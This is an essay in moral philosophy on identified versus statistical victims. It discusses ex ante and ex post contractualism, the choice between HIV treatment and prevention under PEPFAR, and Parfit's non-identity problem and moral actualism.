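Frick's main argument for the ex ante view begins with Ann as the only child with the virus. A guardian who cared only about her welfare would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to save her leg. If we add a second child with the same prospects, whose vaccine doesn't affect Ann's prospects, there is still no reason to give either child the paralysing vaccine. We can go on adding children in this way until there are a million. If Ann then dies, the doctor can truthfully tell her parents that the random vaccine was the best choice for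 her, given everything anyone knew. A doctor who paralysed all million children could not tell any parents that this was the best choice for their child.

Hare (2016) defends the general principle in *Should We Wish Well to All?*. When we deal with one person, it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. A dealing with a group may be made up of many dealings with individuals, so it should also be fine to do what is best in expectation for everybody in the group. Suppose a nurse gives the random vaccine to one child after another, acting rightly each time, and a colleague gives the same injections all at once by pressing a button. It would be strange if the nurse had done nothing wrong and the colleague had committed an atrocity.

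Harmless acts sometimes add up to a harmful one. During a drought, one household can draw water from a village well without hurting anyone, but a thousand households would empty it. The vaccine is different because injecting one child doesn't change any other child's prospects, whereas each household leaves less water for the next. Hare's argument looks sound for risks like the vaccine's. It is less secure when people's fates are connected, so that one person's safety depends on someone else being the victim.

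### Lost names and opaque boxes

Rüger alters the genetic vaccine slightly. Doctors test all the children and find exactly 1,000 whom it cannot help, but the computer fails before anyone reads the names. As far as anyone knows, every child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health, so on Frick's theory the vaccine has become acceptable. Yet the children who will die are the same ones who would have died if the computer had kept working.

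Frick accepts something very close to this. He would allow the vaccine if a test could identify the doomed children but would cost too much, because we can justifiably limit what we spend to learn more about any one child. This reasoning would not excuse an official who deleted the names on purpose, but it does mean that an accidental computer failure can change which children we may leave to die.

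In Rüger's other case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 thick ones, which will crack and disfigure the people inside, permanently lowering each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you don't choose for him, he will kill all 26. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would say you should spare her, because she would lose 10 units of wellbeing and each of the others would lose only 0.5.

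Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which is worth 10 × 25/26 = 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's prospects are worth (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26 = 9.52. All 26 would therefore want him to shoot at the ordinary box, and on the ex ante view you should let him, even though Zeta is still inside it.

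The answer also depends on how many other hostages there are. By the same calculation, we should spare Zeta if there are 19 and kill her if there are 21. Contractualists set out to stop small harms to many people from adding up to outweigh a death, but here they do add up, because each new hostage makes it less likely that any given hostage is in the ordinary box.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer avoids this result by discounting complaints only for objective risk. Zeta is already in the ordinary box, so the shot has a 100 per cent chance of killing her whatever anyone knows, and her complaint isn't discounted. Steuwer compares the case to that of a doctor who must give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. One has disease *x* and the other has disease *y*, but the doctor doesn't know which patient has which, so the treatment with the better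 average result looks best for both. But she knows that their interests conflict, and she would be deceiving herself if she decided as though they didn't.

On this account it matters why a vaccine fails. We may use one that fails through a random mutation, because the children who die are luckless, but not one that fails because of a gene some children already carry, because those children are doomed. This holds even if the two vaccines would kill equally many and we could never identify the victims. Steuwer defends the distinction with the philosopher John Broome's point about fairness, that the loser of a lottery has a weaker complaint if she really could have won. Steuwer argues that this can be true even in a deterministic universe, because a coin toss can be a matter of chance at the level at which people make choices, even if the movements of its particles are not.

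This respect for real chances can lead to more deaths. Steuwer cites a Second World War story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. In the story, only one in four pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific survived their missions. The base could instead have sent only half of them, chosen by lot, with heavier bombs and too little fuel to return. Out of every 100 pilots, 50 would then have died instead of 75, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was right, and would still think so if the pilots took off without knowing who was doomed. But a pilot voting before the draw would have had a good reason to disagree, since the plan would have doubled his chance of survival.

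Steuwer can resist that vote by borrowing a restriction that Frick places on his own theory, the Decomposition Test. Under this test, we must be able to justify a policy as a whole and also justify each step, at the time we take it, to everyone it affects. This lets Frick reject a scheme that picks people at random for dangerous medical experiments. The research might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but after it the experimenters have to justify themselves to the people they are about to harm.

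### How many statistical deaths?

Frick limits the ex ante view in a second way. He considers a trapped miner whose rescue would use up money that could instead make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Improving the mine would prevent two expected deaths, but Frick would still rescue the trapped miner. Nobody would hesitate to rescue him if the alternative were to cut only one other miner's risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and none of the 100 has a stronger claim than that one miner. Rüger points out that the two deaths are far from certain. If the safety work has an independent 2 per cent chance of saving each miner, the chance that it saves two or more is only about 60 per cent.

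With 1,000 other miners, safety work would prevent 20 expected deaths, and Frick thinks that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" in this case. He concludes that it is only one part of morality and that other reasons, such as the effect on people's wellbeing, can override it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the theory identifies important considerations even if it cannot supply a whole ethics of risk.

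The limit is certainly necessary. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, where we can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Since each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, a strict ex ante contractualist saves Ted. In a second version, we can save either Ted's left hand or the trillion people who will die out of a quintillion on other planets, and the strict view still favours saving the hand.

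Francis doubts that Frick can repair this by adding reasons of wellbeing. Those reasons would have to outweigh Ted's claim when 800 lives are at stake, without allowing a great many headaches to outweigh a death. With a principle that did both, we would already know when claims may be added up, and we would no longer need the ex ante theory to decide such cases. Rüger objects that if one side may appeal to reasons outside its theory whenever the theory gives a bad answer, the other side may do so too.

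### What the ex post view forbids

An ex post contractualist can say, for instance, that the paralysing vaccine is better in principle but that a million paralysed legs are too much harm to accept. Without some such exception, the view forbids higher speed limits, major building works and air travel, all of which give many people a modest benefit but will almost certainly kill someone.

The usual defence is that people consent to such risks only because they lack information. A guardian who knew everything would refuse the random vaccine for the child it will fail. This is a good reply if a gene already determines which child that is. If nothing has determined it yet, guardians who knew everything about the present would still all face the same 1 in 1,000 risk, and they would all still accept it.

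Whether a risk is permissible can also depend, puzzlingly, on who decides. Steuwer imagines that polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical, which gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance that it kills anyone is about 1 per cent, perhaps low enough for the county to go ahead. If every county is small enough, each may do the same. But across all 40 million Californians the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent, so the state government is not permitted to add the chemical, although it would affect every resident in exactly the same way. A stricter ex post view, which Zameska describes, ignores how improbable an outcome is and avoids the inconsistency, but only by forbidding the chemical in the counties as well.

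Correlated risks cause a different problem. Suppose the chemical is a gas that is almost certainly harmless but has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing the whole state. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that anyone dies falls from 63 per cent to 1 in 40 million, and every ex post complaint shrinks with it. When everyone lives or dies together, the chance that someone dies equals each person's own chance of dying, so complaints are equally strong on the ex post and ex ante views. In Daniels's example, perfect correlation likewise reduces the strongest ex post claim among the five from 67 to 20.

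Francis describes a case with unequal numbers, in which a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight million New Yorkers, 100 Texans are certain to die of something else, and we can protect only one group. Protecting the New Yorkers prevents 800 expected deaths, against 100 for protecting the Texans. The most common versions of both views still favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim seems too weak to count against certain death. Emma Curran makes the same point about small chances of benefiting future generations.

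Francis would protect New York. On Francis's view, a low probability of harm weakens a person's claim but doesn't make it irrelevant, because relevance depends on what the person stands to lose. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death is a weak claim, but it is a claim against death, so it can be added to others like it. Eight million of these claims are together worth 800 lives. For the same reason, Alice's claim exactly equals the combined claims of the five, or of the 1,000, whether or not their risks are correlated.

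This has a drawback. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a draw with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the drawn ticket dies. We can either stop the draw or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. We would surely let one person run a 1 in 100 million risk of death to prevent that many broken fingers. Francis argues that this person's claim is no stronger when other people hold tickets too, and therefore has to let the draw go ahead, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die. Anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to stay with the ex post view.

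### Merely statistical people

Many duties to help are duties *to* somebody. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) gives the routine example of ignoring a person's SOS, which wrongs that person. It is harder to say whom we wrong when we fail to help a statistical victim. Steuwer simplifies one of Hare's cases. A rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a coin that will save one person if it lands heads and a different person if it lands tails. If the rescuer goes north, neither person in the south can say "you would have saved me", because nobody tossed the coin and there is no fact about how it would have landed.

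The rescuer still owed the southerners something. Each is a definite person who, as Steuwer says, lost a 50 per cent chance of living. If their claims are strong enough to add together, they equal the northerner's, and Steuwer thinks the unfairness of giving all the chances to one person then breaks the tie in favour of going south. Otsuka also thinks the missing fact hardly weakens the case for preventing the greater harm.

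The missing fact matters even less in the clinic. If Alice gets the tablets and one of the five then dies, the family can truthfully say a tablet would have prevented it. If the five get the tablets, perhaps none of them will ever be able to say "I would have died". Refusing to vaccinate can likewise leave a definite victim, even when there is no definite person whom a successful vaccination saved.

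### What favours Alice

Alice is identified, but the case for treating her does not depend on that. Suppose the clinic has six numbered blood samples and knows only that the patient who gave sample four needs all five tablets. A courier can deliver them without anyone at the clinic learning who she is. Every reason Daniels had for treating Alice applies equally to this patient.

If Alice has a stronger claim, it also isn't because she is sicker. Suppose she feels well but will certainly die next month without the tablets, while the other five are already feverish and each have an 80 per cent chance of recovery. The five are now in discomfort and Alice isn't, but if she had a stronger claim before, she still has it. She is worse off only in her prospects, meaning that the whole expected death falls on her.

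Fairness gives us some reason to care about this concentration of risk. If the clinic treats Alice, she is certain to survive and each of the other five has an 80 per cent chance. If it vaccinates the five, they are certain to survive and she is certain to die, which is much less equal. The clinic could equalise everyone's chances by rolling a die, vaccinating the five if it lands on six and treating Alice otherwise. Each person would then have a 5 in 6 chance of living, since each of the five dies only if Alice is treated (5/6) and they are then unlucky (1/5), which has a probability of 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6. In the version with 1,000 tablets, equal chances would require treating Alice 1,000 times out of 1,001. This may be why Daniels expects that version to persuade people whom the first does not.

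The lottery doesn't increase expected deaths as long as both options have one expected death. But if a million people each face a 5 in 1 million risk, equal chances would mean treating Alice almost every time, with about four more deaths on net. The concentration of risk is a poor reason to let four more people die, so Daniels was right to treat it as a tie-breaker, a reason to share chances fairly when the expected deaths are equal.

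## HIV drugs: treating the sick or preventing infection

In the early 2000s, governments and charities faced much the same choice over AIDS as Daniels's imaginary clinic. Antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying in the body, had already made the infection survivable in rich countries, but most people with HIV lived in Africa, where few could get the drugs. A donor with a limited budget could buy treatment for people with AIDS, which it would have to keep buying for as long as they lived, or pay for condoms, safer blood transfusions and other cheap ways to prevent infection. Nobody would ever know who had avoided infection because of a condom, whereas doctors already knew which patients were dying.

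In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to treat two million patients in Africa and the Caribbean. The programme became PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Many health economists thought it a poor use of the money. Canning (2006) concluded in *The Economics of HIV/AIDS in Low-Income Countries* that promoting treatment in poor countries came "at a huge cost in terms of avoidable deaths", because prevention would have averted more of them.

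### How many infections for one patient?

*How economists got Africa's AIDS epidemic wrong* (Sandefur 2023) reviews the figures that economists relied on. A 2002 *Lancet* review estimated that safer transfusions and condoms could prevent an infection for $11 and gain a year of healthy life for $1. Antiretroviral treatment cost several hundred dollars per healthy year gained. In 2006 the World Bank compared 60 ways of fighting major diseases in poorer countries and ranked treatment 45th, at $350 to $500 per healthy year in the easiest settings.

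The number of infections that could be prevented with the money spent treating one patient depends on the price of treatment, which fell very fast. The last price below, from *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention*, covers only the drugs.

| When | Treating one patient for a year | Infections the same money would prevent at $11 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $20,000 | about 1,800 |
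| 2003 (Bush's figure, which was optimistic) | $300 | 27 |
| About 2010 | $169 | 15 |

But $11 cannot have been the cost of preventing every infection. Lamptey and Wilson (2005), in *Scaling Up AIDS Treatment*, report that 4.9 million people caught HIV in 2004, when funding for HIV/AIDS was $6.1 billion. At $11 each, preventing all those infections would have cost about $54 million, less than 1 per cent of that funding. The cheapest opportunities must have been limited, and preventing more infections must have cost far more per infection.

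Suppose preventing an infection really cost fifty times as much, or $550. Treating one person for twenty years at $300 a year costs $6,000, and the same money would still prevent about 11 infections. Without treatment, nearly everyone who caught HIV would eventually die of it, so the donor would be choosing between saving roughly one life and saving roughly 11.

### Equal worth and unequal claims

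Brock and Wikler, who denied that Alice had the strongest claim to the tablets, wrote about this choice in 2009. They start from the premise that every life has equal worth, whether or not we know whose it is and whether we save it now or later. They add that money for HIV will stay short indefinitely and that prevention saves more lives for the same money. Their argument also requires that nothing else about the patients, such as how soon they will die, gives them a claim strong enough to outweigh the extra lives. If all this is right, donors should favour prevention, as long as they choose fairly whom to help. Brock and Wikler insist that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved", in a passage that the philosopher Richard Chappell quotes in *Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* (2012).

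Someone could argue that equal worth supports treatment instead, because if every life matters equally, every patient should get the drugs. Brock and Wikler answer that a government following this rule would soon run out of money. Macklin and Cowan (2012) explain in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs* that Brock and Wikler think the rule belongs in a doctor's personal code of conduct and is no use for setting a budget.

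Frick examines the first premise in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. He questions whether the equal worth of lives rules out giving any priority to identified people, even when everything else is equal. His ex ante theory suggests one way to resist the inference, since people whose lives are worth the same can have claims of different strength. For example, the money that would save a dying patient might instead cut the risk of a fatal infection from 3 to 2 per cent for each of 1,100 villagers. Each villager's claim would be only a hundredth as strong as the patient's.

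This still doesn't mean we should treat the patient, because prevention would avert 11 expected deaths among the villagers. In the mine case, Frick would rescue one man even if that led to two expected deaths, but he thinks the theory goes too far at 20. His judgements don't settle what to do at 11, but at the *Lancet*'s price for prevention they would clearly imply that we should help the villagers.

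Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends some priority for the patient in another way. Stefánsson thinks an increase in a person's chance of survival is usually worth more, morally, when that chance is low, just as a pair of shoes is worth more to someone who has none than to someone who has ten pairs. Suppose, for example, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Treating a patient who would otherwise die raises that value from 0 to 1. Raising 100 people's chances from 98 to 99 per cent also prevents one expected death, but adds only about 0.5 in total. The patient then counts for about as much as two statistical deaths, which is some priority but far too little to outweigh 11.

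Stefánsson allows that an extra chance of survival may become more valuable again when someone is already almost certain to survive. Prevention would then be worth more to people who are nearly safe, and the case for favoring the patient would be weaker.

### Can the healthy wait?

Macklin and Cowan argue that it would be unethical to watch patients with treatable AIDS get worse and die while the drugs they need go to healthy people to prevent infection. By 2012, trials had shown that healthy people could take antiretroviral drugs to avoid infection, a method called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. Patients and healthy people might therefore compete for the same pills in countries that already had too few. Macklin and Cowan accept a duty to prevent as many deaths as possible, but argue that three principles together outweigh it here: the rule of rescue, priority for people in urgent need,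 and priority for the worse off, since sick people are worse off than healthy people at risk. They add that patients are virtually certain to benefit from the drugs, whereas PrEP works only if people at high risk keep taking it.

Macklin and Cowan admit that there is no agreed way to weigh such principles against each other. Chappell complains that they simply assert the result, although Brock and Wikler had already replied to all three. The complaint is fair about priority for the worse off, because Macklin and Cowan do not answer Brock and Wikler's point that the future victim will be just as badly off, as in Alice's case.

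The principle of urgent need is more promising, because it seems to explain why a doctor may treat a dying man before a healthy one without valuing the dying man's life more. Macklin and Cowan follow the philosopher Frances Kamm in measuring urgency by how long someone has left before death. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug. Without it, Ahmed will die tonight and Beth in ten days. If another dose arrives in a week, the clinic should treat Ahmed now, because then both live.

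If no second dose is coming, treating Ahmed first means that Beth dies. Anyone who still thinks Ahmed should get the dose must explain why dying sooner gives him a stronger claim, and can no longer say that treating him first buys time. Brock and Wikler therefore confine the principle to temporary shortages. Macklin and Cowan agree that the shortage of HIV treatment is persistent, but say, without further argument, that urgent need still "does seem relevant".

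It is also doubtful that healthy people can wait. A woman whose partner has HIV may catch it this month, and no later programme can undo the infection. A man who has the virus but still has a strong immune system might safely wait years for treatment. If urgency means how soon we must act to prevent the harm, her need could be more urgent than his, though not more urgent than that of a patient close to death.

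### What happens over ten years

Today's statistical victims will need treatment later if nobody protects them. In an illustrative example with simplified numbers, a region has 1,000 patients and can afford to treat 1,000 people a year. Another 200 people catch HIV every year and need treatment from the next year on. Everyone on treatment survives, and anyone who needs it but doesn't get it dies within the year. Preventing one infection costs as much as treating one patient for two years. The region can spend its whole budget on treatment or use a fifth of it to prevent 100 infections a year.

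| | Everything on treatment | A fifth on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| People treated each year | 1,000 | 800 |
| New infections each year | 200 | 100 |
| People needing treatment, from year 2 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Deaths in year 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Deaths in each later year | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths over ten years | 1,800 | 1,100 |

Treating everyone looks much better in the first year, when it saves 200 patients. From the second year on, it leaves 300 more people needing treatment than prevention does, and 100 more of them die each year. Total deaths under the two policies are equal after three years, and after ten years prevention has saved 700 more people. An official who decides each year by considering only who is sickest at the time will always choose treatment.

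The more prevention costs, the longer it takes to catch up with treatment. If preventing an infection costs as much as *c* years of treatment, the death tolls are equal after *c* + 1 years. That is three years when *c* is 2, but 31 years when *c* is 30, and few people would let patients die now for such a distant and uncertain gain. In real epidemics the benefit comes even later, because people with HIV usually stay well for years before they need treatment to survive.

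A more realistic model by Joshua Salomon and colleagues, which Lamptey and Wilson describe, projected the epidemic in Africa to 2020. Focusing on treatment would prevent at most 6 per cent of new infections and reduce AIDS deaths by 13 per cent. Focusing on prevention would avert 36 per cent of infections and, by 2020, reduce deaths about as much as treatment would, but it would save fewer lives in the first five to ten years. Doing both well would prevent 55 per cent of infections and 27 per cent of deaths. The number of people on treatment in 2020 would range from 4.2 million, if treatment and prevention reinforced each other, to 9.2 million, if countries relied on treatment and it had mixed effects. The model therefore supports part of the argument for prevention, which would reduce the number of future patients but wouldn't save more lives by 2020 than treatment unless the two were combined.

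If all 1,000 patients in the illustrative region are already on treatment, moving a fifth of the budget also means taking drugs away from 200 of them in the first year, which many people would refuse to do. *From Death Sentence to Debt Sentence* describes stopping treatment as an act that ends the lives of identifiable people, which differs morally from failing to start it. Patients who have begun treatment may also have organised their lives around a promise that it will continue. These are reasons to keep commitments to people who are already getting help. They don't show that a patient who has never had the drugs has a stronger claim than someone who will need them later.

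In *Yet Another Inconvenient Truth* (2010), from the Center for Global Development, the demographer John Bongaarts and the economist Mead Over accepted this distinction. They wanted donors to keep treating current patients while protecting and expanding funding for prevention and other cheap ways to save lives. Suppose the region in the illustration gets enough new money to treat another 200 people a year. If it spends that money on prevention instead, no current patient loses their drugs, and 900 people die over ten years rather than 1,600.

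Donors may find it harder to keep every promise of treatment as patients live longer. Over (2008), in *Prevention Failure*, warned that new infections were outpacing the number of people getting treatment, and that lifelong treatment could eventually take up half of all US foreign assistance. A donor who starts treating someone therefore makes a commitment that limits what is available for other people decades later.

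### When treatment also prevents infection

All these calculations assume that treating a patient helps only the patient. A trial called HPTN 052 showed that this is false. In nine countries, researchers recruited 1,763 couples in which only one partner had HIV. The infected partners were still fairly healthy, with 350 to 550 CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to start antiretroviral drugs immediately. The rest waited until their count fell to around 250 or they developed an AIDS-related illness.

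In 2011 the trial's monitoring board found such a large difference between the groups that the comparison ended four years early. Genetic tests had traced 28 new infections to the partner who already had HIV. Of these, 27 were in couples who had waited to start treatment and one was in a couple who had started immediately. Immediate treatment had reduced these infections by 96 per cent. In the final results, published in 2016, the reduction was 93 per cent.

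Among the couples in the trial who waited to start treatment, about 1.7 in 100 passed on the virus each year, compared with 0.1 in 100 among those who started immediately. Preventing one infection therefore took treating about 60 people for a year. This is a modest effect, partly because all the couples also got condoms and counselling, but it comes on top of the benefit to the patient.

Preventing one infection takes nearly as many pills with PrEP as with treatment. In one trial that Macklin and Cowan cite, PrEP reduced infections among the partners of people with HIV by 62 to 73 per cent. If 3 in 100 people at risk would catch HIV in a year and PrEP prevents 70 per cent of those infections, giving it to 100 people for a year prevents 2.1 infections, or one for about every 48 people. Giving the same pills to 48 patients with HIV would prevent about 0.8 of an infection and also keep the patients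 alive.

So when the scarce resource is pills, Macklin and Cowan are probably right, but they can reach their conclusion by counting deaths, without giving the sick any special priority. Even among people with a 10 per cent yearly risk, it takes about 14 people on PrEP to prevent one infection, and by the rule above, the death tolls would take 15 years to become equal. Chappell's charge that Macklin and Cowan's policy would cause more people to die of AIDS holds only if PrEP saves more lives than giving the same pills to patients, and on these numbers that would take more than 15 years.

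The case for cheaper kinds of prevention still holds. If condoms can prevent an infection for the price of two years of treatment, preventing one through treatment costs about thirty times as much. Macklin and Cowan do not dispute this. They limit their conclusion to antiretroviral drugs and would leave money in the prevention budget for condoms, male circumcision and counselling, so they consider their conclusion consistent with Brock and Wikler's. They rank early treatment for healthier people with HIV second, after treatment for those who already need it and ahead of PrEP.

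But this ranking brings the conflict back in a different form. A pill for someone with advanced AIDS may save their life this year, while a pill for someone who has HIV but feels well may do more to protect other people. Frick argues that treatment as prevention does not remove the moral choice, and he is right about cases like this. The benefit to a whole population is also less certain than the benefit to couples. *The disconnect between individual level and population level HIV* (2019) reports that treatment stops people from infecting their partners, but that studies of whole populations had not found a similar fall in new infections as countries expanded treatment. The review suggests this may be because researchers paid too little attention to how much risk varies within a population.

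### Budgets and prices that moved

The economists of the 2000s also treated the budget and the price of drugs as fixed. Piot, Zewdie and Türmen (2002) objected at the time in *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic*. They estimated that care cost 28 times as much as prevention, down from more than 200 times two years earlier, and expected the ratio to keep falling. They also argued that expanding treatment might itself lower the price by attracting more manufacturers. This is roughly what happened. Demand led Indian companies to make generic versions, and PEPFAR began buying them.

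PEPFAR also brought in new money, $10 billion of the $15 billion that Bush requested. Sandefur argues that without the programme, most of that $10 billion would not have gone to condoms or anything else that saved lives abroad. If so, donors were choosing between treating one patient and doing nothing, not between one patient and 11 people at risk.

One reader of Sandefur's article replied that this doesn't justify the decision to favour treatment. Congress had already approved the money by 2005, when the economist Emily Oster argued publicly that prevention would save more lives. The total was fixed for the time being, but somebody still had to divide it between treatment and prevention. Sandefur answered that prevention had no comparable record of working on a large scale. That is a reason to doubt the estimates for prevention, but it doesn't give sick people a stronger claim, because it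 would count just as much against an unproven treatment.

### The waiver of February 2025

A more recent US policy did mostly put people who were already ill first. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid while it reviewed the spending. A State Department waiver at the start of February allowed PEPFAR to resume HIV treatment, testing, and care to stop mothers from passing the virus to their babies. It allowed PrEP only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. Other people at high risk could not get PrEP through PEPFAR during the pause, even if they were already taking it.

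The order of priority resembles Macklin and Cowan's, but their reason for it did not apply. They assumed that every pill given to a healthy person might leave a patient without one. In 2025 the immediate limit was a government's decision to stop paying, and refusing PrEP to a man who had taken it for a year did not make his pills available to a patient.

The exception is hard to explain as priority for actual sufferers, because a pregnant woman on PrEP is healthy and, as far as anyone knows, so is her baby. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would help pay for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly preventive injection, for up to two million people, again giving priority to pregnant and breastfeeding women.

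## Two medical programmes: victims who do not exist yet

Nearly everyone at risk in the cases so far was already alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a case in which none of the victims exist yet when officials choose whom to help. The officials have enough money for only one of two medical programmes. Both would prevent the same disability, which isn't trivial but leaves people with lives well worth living.

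If a pregnant woman has Condition J, the child she is carrying will have a certain disability unless she gets a simple treatment. If a woman has Condition K when she conceives, her child will have the same disability. Condition K can't be treated, but it always goes away within two months. Officials can either test millions of pregnant women and treat those with J, or test millions of women who hope to get pregnant and advise those with K to wait.

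| | Pregnancy testing | Preconception testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled births a year with neither programme | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Disabled births a year with this programme | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What happens to a child who would have had the disability | The same child is born healthy | That child never exists, and the couple later have a different, healthy child |

Neither programme could start for a year, so nobody has yet conceived any of these children.

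Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. Whichever one the officials cancel, 1,000 people a year will have the disability. If the officials cancel pregnancy testing, a treatment could have cured those people, but Parfit stipulates that they never find this out, so it doesn't make their lives harder. They are no worse off than the people who would have had the disability if the officials had cancelled preconception testing instead. If preconception testing worked in even a few more cases, he would choose it. He knows some people who disagree, and more who agree.

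### The non-identity problem

Parfit's case depends on the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month or more later, they would have had someone else. So a woman with Condition K who waits two months to conceive has a different child, rather than giving the same child a better start. If nobody warns her and she has a disabled son, a warning would not have made his life better, because she would have waited and he would never have lived. His life is worth living, so the lack of a warning was not worse for him, yet most people think it would have been better if someone had warned her. The *non-identity problem* is the problem of explaining what is wrong with such a choice when it is worse for nobody.

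Parfit illustrates the problem with a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and he was outraged at the thought that things might have gone better without him. Parfit answers that the politician was suggesting this and was right, because the mother could have waited and given a different child a better start. But she did nothing to her actual son that gave him reason to complain.

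The same thing happens on a larger scale when a society uses up its resources, lives slightly better for three centuries, and leaves later people much worse off than they might have been. This policy changes whom people meet and when they conceive. After three centuries there may be nobody alive who would have been born if the society had conserved its resources, so the people living in the depleted world would owe their existence to the depletion. Parfit suggests asking how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

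Parfit concludes that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, he thinks it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle applies to the two programmes, but not to choices that change how many people will live, such as those that lead to human extinction.

### Who can complain?

The opposing view is that only people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, can have a complaint. Cancelling pregnancy testing would leave 1,000 people a year with a disability they would otherwise have escaped, while cancelling preconception testing would leave nobody in that position. An official who has to justify the decision to each person affected therefore has a reason to choose pregnancy testing.

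Parfit replies that the people whom pregnancy testing would cure have no stronger claim than the others, since the others would have an equal claim if a cure for them were possible. This won't persuade an opponent, who thinks the others have no claim to be cured. The opponent will find it harder to say how much this difference matters. Suppose pregnancy testing would help one child a year and preconception testing would still prevent 1,000 disabled births. Someone who counts only complaints has to choose pregnancy testing. It is much more plausible to treat the child's complaint as a tie-breaker, or as a reason to accept slightly worse results.

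The view also protects fewer people the further ahead we look. If a policy will eventually lead to a society made up entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed, the view lets us treat those people as badly as we like, as long as their lives are worth living.

### Kate's choice

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines moral actualism, a broader view, as the claim that our moral reasons concern only actual people, meaning "those who have existed, do exist, or will exist". This seems to explain why it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, but not wrong to refrain from creating someone who would be happy. A miserable person we create can complain about what we did, but a happy person we don't create never exists to complain.

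*What is Moral Actualism?* (Bax 2023) retells an objection to actualism from *Voices from another world* (Hare 2007). Kate has to create either Jack or Jane, and whichever one she creates will be miserable enough to prefer never to have existed. If she creates Jack, he is an actual person, and it would have been better for him if she had created Jane. Kate has no preference, so actualism implies that she should have created Jane. By the same reasoning, if she creates Jane, she should have created Jack. She cannot defend creating Jack by pointing out that Jane would have suffered just as much, because Jane never exists and so her suffering doesn't count under actualism.

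The result is stranger when one life would be much worse than the other. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) gives an example in which Adam's life would have a value of −5 and Eve's −100, while never existing counts as 0.

| What the agent does | Who counts | Value for that person if she creates Adam | Value for that person if she creates Eve | What she should have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
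| Creates Adam | Adam | −5 | 0 | Create Eve |
| Creates Eve | Eve | 0 | −100 | Create Adam |

Someone who creates Adam has apparently done the less terrible thing, and actualism implies that she was wrong not to create Eve. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, points out that this isn't a strict dilemma, because one option is always permissible. But it is always the option she didn't choose, so she cannot use the theory to decide what to do.

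Some actualists have tried to repair the view. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Jack Spencer denies that an act can be permissible only as long as nobody does it. On one version of his theory, the agent in a case like this should choose the act that leaves the least to regret, and therefore should create Adam. But Campbell and Kaczmarek show that the repaired theories still fail in other cases. In one such case, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, and curing it would require a great sacrifice from her.

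| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Her child |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have a child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have a child | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, only her own interests count, and she could have had 12 units instead of 10. If she has a child without the cure, she and the child have 11 in total and could have had 12. So she acts permissibly only if she takes the cure and has a happy child, which leaves her 8 units worse off than staying childless. People adopt actualism largely because they think nobody has a duty to create happy people, but in this case it implies that Wilma has that duty.

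### Nobody can name them yet

Bax's solution is to count only people who exist at the time of the choice. Neither Jack nor Jane exists when Kate chooses, so neither counts, and Kate may create either. Bax compares future people to a future partner, to whom we owe no fidelity until we meet.

A case of Parfit's poses a problem for this view. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The child did not exist when the glass was left, but the same child would have walked through unharmed if the person had buried the glass. Bax could reply that we should hold ourselves to a standard of care for later generations without owing it to any of them. But the child seems to have more to complain about than someone failing to meet their own standards.

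Two kinds of future victim are easy to confuse. Some will exist whatever we do, although nobody can say yet who they are, such as the child in the wood and the children whom pregnancy testing would cure. Others, such as the disabled children of women with Condition K, will exist only if we make a particular choice. The non-identity problem concerns only the second kind.

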